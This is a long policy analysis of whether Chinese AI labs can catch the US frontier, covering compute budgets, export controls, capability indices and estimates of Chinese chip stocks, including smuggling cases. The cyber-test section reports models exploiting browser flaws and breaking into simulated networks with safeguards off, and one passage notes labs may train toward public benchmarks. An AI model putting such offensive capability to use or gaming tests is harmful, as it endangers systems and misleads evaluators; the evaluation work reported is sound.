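# Whether Chinese AI labs will reach the frontier as their compute grows, and what a change of leadership would mean

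## The question, the labs and the argument from compute

Chinese companies build AI models that trail the best American ones by some months, using a fraction of the computing power, or compute. Whether more compute would bring them to the frontier is a long-running question in AI policy. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, revived it on 16 July 2026 by releasing Kimi K3, a large language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. K3 is open-weight, which means that anyone with enough hardware can download its parameters and run it. Moonshot put them online on 27 July, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot ranked the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then the strongest public models, and ahead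 of the others it tested.

About a week earlier SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centres, had expressed a common view when it wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes that line and a response from Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind. She argued that US export controls and the enormous data-centre budgets of American cloud companies both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability.

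Observers disagreed about how much K3 had narrowed the US lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the "commanding lead" gone. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute put the gap at "a matter of weeks". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, put it at three to five months, down from an earlier, debated six to nine months. By late November observers were more doubtful about the Chinese labs, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that their lag might grow to as much as nine months.

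### The labs

DeepSeek is the Chinese lab best known abroad. It belongs to High-Flyer, an algorithmic-trading hedge fund co-founded in 2015 by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the most advanced at the time, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many. DeepSeek's R1 model set off an earlier round of this debate in January 2025, when Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day.

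Moonshot makes the Kimi models and raised about $7.5 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen models, which programmers around the world use as a base for their own systems. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax, a smaller lab, listed there the same month. It matters here mostly because its prospectus and Z.ai's disclosed what each company spends on compute. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a lab called Seed. *EA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, compares the lab's Seed 2.1 Pro with other models. ByteDance's executives want to build models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

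On the American side, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and serves around a billion people. Anthropic makes Claude. Both rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' very large stocks of chips. SpaceXAI makes Grok, and its parent, SpaceX, rents out part of its computing capacity, some of it to Anthropic and Google.

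The two groups differ most in money. Huxiu puts the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at about $2 billion, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between the large technology companies is smaller but still wide. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

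### What a lab does with compute

Training a new model starts with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), while the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Moonshot pretrained an earlier flagship on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that a program or another model can grade, such as coding problems, and training reinforces the behavior that earned good grades. This stage also uses a lot of compute, because the model has to generate text for every attempt, often a great deal of it.

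Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price a training run with a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion of them for each token. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations over the full training run. Nvidia's H800 chip peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the run achieves a quarter of that peak, it takes about 3.3 million chip-hours, and at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, pretraining costs $5 million to $10 million. DeepSeek reported similar figures for its V3 model, 2.8 million chip-hours and $5.6 million.

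Sums like these cover only the final training run, though they led many people to think that frontier AI had become cheap. Before that run, a lab does small-scale experiments to find out which ideas work, generates synthetic training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For the two Chinese companies, over the most recent twelve months on record, they found 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. A lab that can see which ideas worked for its rivals should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but three companies with wide error bars are too few to settle the question. The difference in budgets is a firmer finding, since OpenAI's was more than ten times the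 other two combined.

The remaining compute serves users. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs and progress, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its capacity about evenly between research and serving in 2025. Lambert suggests that Chinese labs could put a larger share into training because fewer people used their products. That advantage shrinks as their products gain users. Within 48 hours of K3's launch, demand had pushed Moonshot's cluster close to its limit, and the company stopped selling new consumer subscriptions, TechNode (2026) reported. Releasing a model's weights can relieve some of this pressure, because other companies can then run the model on their own machines.

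### Counting compute

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Labs now use this low-precision format widely for both training and serving models. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second, so Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100e. The B300-equivalent (B300e) is based on Nvidia's newer B300 chip and equals roughly 2.5 H100e.

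Both units describe chips on paper. An H800 counts as a full H100e, for instance, although it exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly, which matters in a training run that spans thousands of them. With that caution, Epoch AI's estimates for the American labs at the end of 2025 are:

| Lab | H100e (median) | 90% range | B300e (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 700,000 |
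| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 630,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 480,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 400,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 250,000 |

A million H100e is enough to run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, at the same time.

### The first export controls

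Part of the gap results from American policy. On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted the sale to China of AI chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Officials expected compliant chips to take Nvidia years to design. Instead, Nvidia disabled part of the A100's interconnect by blowing fuses on finished chips and sold the result as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 with minor re-engineering. Both new chips kept the processing power of the originals. Nvidia's sales to China over the next twelve months exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI.

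In October 2023 the US government changed the thresholds to block these chips as well. Nvidia responded with the H20, a much slower chip that it could sell in China from early 2024 until the government stopped those exports in April 2025. The rules have changed again since then, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a policy that is still divided between making deals with China and strict enforcement.

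DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, which were close to the best chips in the world and legal to buy for a year. CSIS concludes that the lab's rise largely reflects flaws in the 2022 rules, so its early success is weaker evidence than it first seemed that a lab can do without good hardware.

### The catch-up argument

The case for a future Chinese lead is easy to state:

1. Chinese labs already come close to the frontier with little compute.
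2. Compute drives capability, so a lab with more of it builds better models.
3. Chinese labs' compute will grow.
4. Therefore Chinese labs will lead.

It is hard to dispute that Chinese labs work with little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the fullest treatment of the argument, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. How close Chinese labs come to the frontier depends on the measure used.

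Compute and capability are closely linked across the industry, but less closely when individual labs are compared, since a lab can waste compute or use it on the wrong thing. Epoch AI points out that the modern language model, the laws that relate a model's performance to its scale, and the first reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had compute to spare. But in July 2026 Lambert ranked Anthropic first, Moonshot third and Google DeepMind seventh, although DeepMind had probably entered the year with more compute than Anthropic and certainly had far more than Moonshot.

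The Chinese labs are clearly trying to expand their compute. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek and Z.ai are both building gigawatt-scale data centres. For comparison, OpenAI's entire fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to notes from a meeting with investors, which circulated widely in China, Liang hopes to spend DeepSeek's first outside funding, about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), within half a year.

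Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because US labs are adding compute too, which advances the frontier. The argument also needs a premise that its supporters often leave unstated, that Chinese labs' compute will grow *faster* than that of US labs.

A Chinese lab with less compute than OpenAI can catch up only if its compute grows faster. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth as much and both quadruple their compute every year. After five years the Chinese lab will still have a tenth as much, and the absolute gap will be about a thousand times larger. If it instead grows eightfold a year while OpenAI grows fourfold, it will draw level in a little more than three years. Relative growth matters for countries too. China's compute would grow in 2026 with or without a ban on chip exports, but its growth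 relative to America's would differ greatly. IFP, a Washington think tank that favours export controls, estimated in October 2025 that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 under a total ban with no smuggling, and less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China a cut-down version of its newest chip.

More efficient algorithms can help a lab catch up sooner. Researchers use the term effective compute for physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A lab that gets three times as much out of each chip as its rival needs only a third as many chips to match it, and in the example above it would catch up in under two years. Epoch AI notes that a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both labs adopt the same improvement, so the gain has to be one that the rival lacks.

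Epoch AI names three ways a lab with little compute can gain such an edge. It can invent better methods faster than rivals with more compute, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models (distillation). Only invention can take a lab past the frontier, because a lab at the front has nobody left to copy. So a lab that gets close with little compute won't necessarily get ahead with more. To the extent that it got close by copying, its efficiency advantage will shrink as it catches up, and it will then need nearly as much compute as the leader. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that distillation reduces the compute a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It also guessed, with little confidence, that the overall compute gap between the United States and China had been roughly steady for some years, and that this was why the capability gap had been steady too. If so, Chinese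 labs' compute has already grown fast for years without narrowing the capability gap.

### Three degrees of success

"Lead" can mean several things, some harder to achieve than others. Here, parity means matching the frontier within weeks, a narrow lead means being ahead by a few months, and a durable lead means staying ahead while the rival tries to catch up.

Parity is the easiest outcome to argue for, because a lab that copies quickly and has a moderate amount of compute might reach it even if the compute gap never closes. K3 came close enough that some observers announced parity. However, they were comparing public models, and a lab can match all of those and still be behind the frontier. Fortune (2026) noted at K3's launch that Anthropic built Fable 5 on Claude Mythos 5, a model it offers only to a small number of enterprises.

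A Chinese lab could take a narrow lead through one good idea, or by releasing a strong model while the American labs are between releases. DeepSeek showed that a Chinese lab can move fast enough when it released a reasoning model before many US companies did. Lambert thinks K3 should make most people consider an outright Chinese lead in the near future more likely, but he still expects American companies to make the best models because they can raise more capital.

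It is very hard to argue that a Chinese lead would last without the unspoken premise that Chinese labs' compute grows faster than American labs'. American labs would copy a Chinese leader just as Chinese labs now copy them, and open weights would make that easier. They could also use their larger fleets of chips to run more AI systems on AI research, which Epoch AI expects to matter much more within a few years. A Chinese lab that was ahead with less compute would have to keep out-inventing rivals who could download its models, read its technical reports and run many more experiments.

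## How far behind Chinese models are

Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Less than two months later, a US government agency judged that the strongest Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind. Both figures can be right, because the first is a difference in ratings and the second a difference in time, and the two organisations used different tests on different models. Most of the public disagreement about the gap comes from such choices of measure, tests and models.

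### Preference votes

The Stanford figure uses ratings from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. The top models were rated around 1,500 at the time, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means the American model would win about 56% of votes. The 2.7% figure means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing the predicted votes.

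Votes also measure what people like in an answer, which can differ from what a model can do. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that when Kimi K3 launched, it led Arena's web design contest, ahead of Claude Fable 5. But K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published.

### Item response theory

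A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a program, a person or another model can grade. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so ten percentage points on one can mean much more than ten on another. Epoch AI and the US government's testers both handle this with item response theory, a method from the study of exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from a table of which students got which questions right, and here the AI models are the students.

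The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes as a single scale built from many benchmarks, predicts a model's score on a benchmark with a logistic formula:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − d)))

θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise beyond that point. Anthropic has its own version of the index, on which the difficulty of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, is slightly below 130. From that and the capability of Claude 3 Opus, an old Anthropic model, the formula predicts a score just under 50%. The model actually scored 50.4%.

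Fitting the index starts with a table of models' benchmark scores, in which many cells can be empty. Each model gets a provisional capability, and each benchmark gets a provisional difficulty and slope. A computer adjusts these values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scale needs two fixed points, because stretching or shifting it would leave the predictions unchanged. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 is at exactly 150. Those models came out about 14 months apart, in June 2024 and August 2025.

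An invented example shows why this matters for the gap. Suppose one model has a capability of 150 and another 158, and both take two benchmarks with a slope of 0.1. They would score 88% and 94% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130, and 27% and 45% on a hard one with a difficulty of 160. Someone who looked only at the easy benchmark would report that the models were nearly equal.

### The average lag

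By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, in data through December 2025.

Much of that range comes from the timing of releases. In July 2025 a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, slightly more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored in March, so it was about four months behind. Chinese models released in the autumn, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, also scored about 145, while the American frontier rose to 154 with Gemini 3 Pro. By December the lag had roughly doubled, because a lag measured this way grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out.

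Individual scores are also uncertain. In the December data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. In a later version that includes models up to May 2026, Epoch AI gave it 146.5. That revision equals more than a month of progress at the pace between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Later data give a smaller figure for the lag. From January 2026 on, the best open-weight models were an average of four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones. This is a different comparison, since it leaves out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, and would include an open American one. Points also do not convert into months at a constant rate, because the frontier rises in jumps. Epoch AI likens the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, although the average lag was only four months.

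### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The estimate of eight months comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's flagship of April 2026, on nine benchmarks. Its statistical model is simpler than Epoch AI's. It applies to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and it has no slope:

probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

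CAISI then converts θ to a scale on which a gain of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task and a gain of 400 multiplies them by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, close to the 749 of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. The American model most like V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

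The scores on the separate benchmarks are more informative than the total:

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
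| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5. Nearly all of the gap comes from the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where it was 33 to 39 points behind. CAISI weights its five domains equally, and two of these three are the only benchmarks in their domains. Under that rule, the three make up half of the total weight in this table. Someone who cared mostly about mathematics and science would conclude that V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6, a model about two months old.

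There are other reasons for caution. The formula has no slope, so it treats every task as equally good at telling strong models from weak ones, which is rarely true. A single capability number also poorly describes a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. CAISI estimated the CTF-Archive-Diamond score from a subset of the tasks, and outsiders cannot check PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI also ran every model in the same simple agent program with a limited number of tokens, which is fair in one sense but can penalise a model that does best in other software or with more tokens. The US government, which restricts chip sales to China, also has an interest in evidence that China is behind.

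CAISI guarded against some of these problems by choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that the model was running properly. Private tasks also have a large advantage, since a lab cannot train on them. DeepSeek's report used a different set of benchmarks, on which V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. Changing the tests therefore changed the estimated lag by six months. CAISI's method is open to dispute, but DeepSeek's selection is weaker evidence, because a developer can choose which results to publish after seeing them.

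### Kimi K3 and the two kinds of gap

The lags given so far are backward-looking. They measure the time since the frontier was at the level of today's best Chinese model. A forward-looking gap is the time Chinese labs will need to reach today's frontier. The two measures are equal if both sides advance at the same steady speed, but the forward-looking gap will usually be longer if the frontier has just jumped.

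scaling01 worked out both for Kimi K3. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for the model, so the analyst computed a preliminary one from the available benchmarks and got 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That placed K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Counting back from K3's launch on 16 July gives 5.3 months to the first and 4.4 months to the second. The true backward-looking gap should be somewhere in between.

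The analyst also drew a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measured the distance between the lines. This method depends less on release dates, but it can hide a real change of pace. The same calculations on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking by a benchmarking firm, gave much smaller gaps:

| Scale | Gap between neighbouring models | Gap between trend lines |
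|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months (central estimate 1.5) | 2.9 months |
| ECI (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The Artificial Analysis index averages a model's test scores, using weights that the firm chooses. In July, tests of AI agents and short coding tasks made up 58% of the weight. scaling01 objects that the average ignores how hard each test is and how well it separates strong models, and regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. The ECI relies less on hand-picked weights, but its results still depend on which benchmarks it includes.

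Kimi K3 seems to have done better on Artificial Analysis's tests than on others. scaling01 had predicted an ECI of 158.3 from K3's Artificial Analysis score and the usual relation between the two scales. The estimate from actual benchmarks was almost three points lower, though still within the margin of error. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Moonshot's 35 launch benchmarks included no test of this kind, and 24 of them concerned vision or agents.

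The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese models would take to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. scaling01 converted Anthropic's figures into an ECI of about 161. If recent trends continued, Moonshot and Z.ai would each reach that level in late December 2026, 8.6 and 8.8 months after Mythos Preview came out. On the trend for Chinese models as a whole, it would take 11 months. Counted from the day K3 came out, the expected wait for the two labs was between five and six months.

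Mythos Preview did not change K3's backward-looking gap, because K3 was well below Mythos Preview's level. The backward-looking gap is the one a company needs if it wants last winter's best model at a lower price. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare for the spread of a new capability needs the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast and much less certain.

### Cyber tests

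Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than expected from its general scores. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it together in the week after its launch. On ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and tries to turn it into a working attack, with credit for each stage. K3 scored 32%, significantly below the newest frontier models but above the 24% of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model on this test. K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its own choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models reached that stage in 20 tasks on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

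The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into all of it takes 32 steps, or around 20 hours for a human expert. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven.

The lag in months depends on whether one counts the first success or reliable success. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). K3 completed it once about three months later, but was still far less reliable at it than the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they rated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.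 The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it included a deliberately planted route for the attacker. The evaluators tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so the results show what those models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

Other estimates of the cyber lag are similar. In July AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3, using a cyber version of the ECI.

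Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. On 8 December AISI reported that the model, released in October, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. That implies a lag of about four months, and AISI concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap has "broadly held". Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so its engineers might have been able to build something stronger. But the American frontier had also advanced. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete the hardest network, whereas AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved its hardest range to date, Zero Energy, in every completed run.

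### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the new index

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. The model has the same base as K3 but was trained with much more reinforcement learning. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, three behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Willison wrote on launch day, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. By December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

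On 27 October, four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 led both versions with a score of 58, while K3.1 Pro dropped from 55 to 46 and GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57. Nobody had retrained these models in the meantime, so K3.1 Pro fell further behind mainly because the index changed.

Version 5 consists of nine tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists their weights. Multiplying the difference in scores by the weight shows how much each test adds to the gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5:

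| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (real coding projects) | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These four tests account for at least 11 of the 12 points, and Artificial Analysis added or replaced all four in version 5. K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of any model, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test that Artificial Analysis kept from the old version.

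One possible explanation is that Chinese labs train towards well-known tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) is concerned about this for labs in general, and when it revised the index in September, it added private tests "to prevent gaming". Private tasks or answers now account for 60% of version 5. scaling01 points out that the skills in the older index were also easy to practise with reinforcement learning. Training on the outputs of stronger models could have raised scores too. Yet K3.1 Pro had its largest deficits on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. Targeting may explain part of the change, but the new tests are also harder. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 problems that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Removing easy problems spreads out the scores at the top, as in the invented example of the two benchmarks.

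Scores from different versions of the index are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. In September, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reported a score of 57 for the original K3, three points behind Claude Fable 5. In October, *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reported 44 for the same model. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the October version, 11 points higher than K3, but comparing that 55 with K3's September score would wrongly suggest that the new model was worse.

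Artificial Analysis has also introduced a Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. EconoTimes reported that K3.1 Pro reached the level of an earlier American model on this index 93 days after that model, but did not name it. K3.1 Pro can therefore be 12 points behind on one index and about three months behind on another. The ECI would be a useful check, but its gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months applies to K3, not its successor.

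Moonshot was well ahead of the other Chinese labs on version 5. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 both scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and 4 behind Claude Haiku 5.5, a much cheaper Anthropic model. Flash's total may understate what DeepSeek can do, since its name suggests a smaller and faster model than V4 Pro. Flash also had the best FrontierCode score of any open-weight model, ahead of K3.1 Pro. Still, Moonshot was mostly responsible for the small gap between the best Chinese model and the frontier in the autumn of 2026.

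### Unreleased models and token efficiency

All these comparisons use the dates on which labs released or announced their models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before outsiders did. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but if American labs routinely hold finished models for longer, the real lag is longer than the public one by the difference. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month.

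In July scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back finished versions of GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, and argued that their release would end talk of Chinese labs catching up. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were both public by October, but the results were mixed. K3.1 Pro was two points ahead of both on the old Artificial Analysis index and 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the new one.

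Benchmark scores also don't measure how many tokens a model uses to reach its answers. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens on the old index's tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This matters most to a lab that is short of chips. All else equal, if a model needs twice as many tokens per task, the lab can serve only half as many users or run half as many agents on the same hardware.

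Changing a model's effort setting can affect its score more than switching to another model. On version 5, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. K3.1 Pro scored 46, about halfway between the two. Comparing models at equal cost could therefore give a different gap from comparing them with no limit on thinking, and the difference would not necessarily favour the American models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. These are costs to the customer, and a lab can sell at thin margins or at a loss, so they are only a rough guide to how much compute a model uses.

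## How much compute Chinese labs have and where it comes from

No reliable public figure exists for China's compute. Chinese labs seldom disclose how many chips they use, smugglers publish no accounts, and the four big American cloud companies would not tell the newsletter ChinaTalk what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms. The most detailed attempt at a total is Aqib Zakaria's count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, which adds up four sources:

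| Source | H100e (central estimate) | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The total equals about 1.1 million B300e, or a seventh of all the AI compute that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

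The range for the total adds up the four low ends and the four high ends, which would be correct if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4 million. But the ranges for smuggling and rental are themselves based on guesses, so the wider range is probably safer.

### Legal imports

Sales by Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD are the easiest to count because both companies publish accounts. Zakaria estimates that China bought about 198,000 A100s before the first export controls, then 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the US government blocked those too. China bought far more H20s, about 1.5 million by April 2025, but the H20 is so slow at arithmetic that these amount to only 224,000 H100e, just under half of the legal total.

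The count does not subtract chips that have worn out. It leaves out the H200, a chip with the H100's arithmetic speed and better memory, because Chinese orders for it had not yet been approved.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100e up to the end of 2025. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that sent them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

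Neither case proves that all those chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers there, and the chips missing from a Malaysian data centre could be anywhere. But most smuggling is probably never discovered. Epoch AI's researchers guessed that about a quarter of it is, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e. They also made an estimate from the Chinese side of the trade, multiplying the number of vendors by the volume each sells, and got 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave a final figure of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

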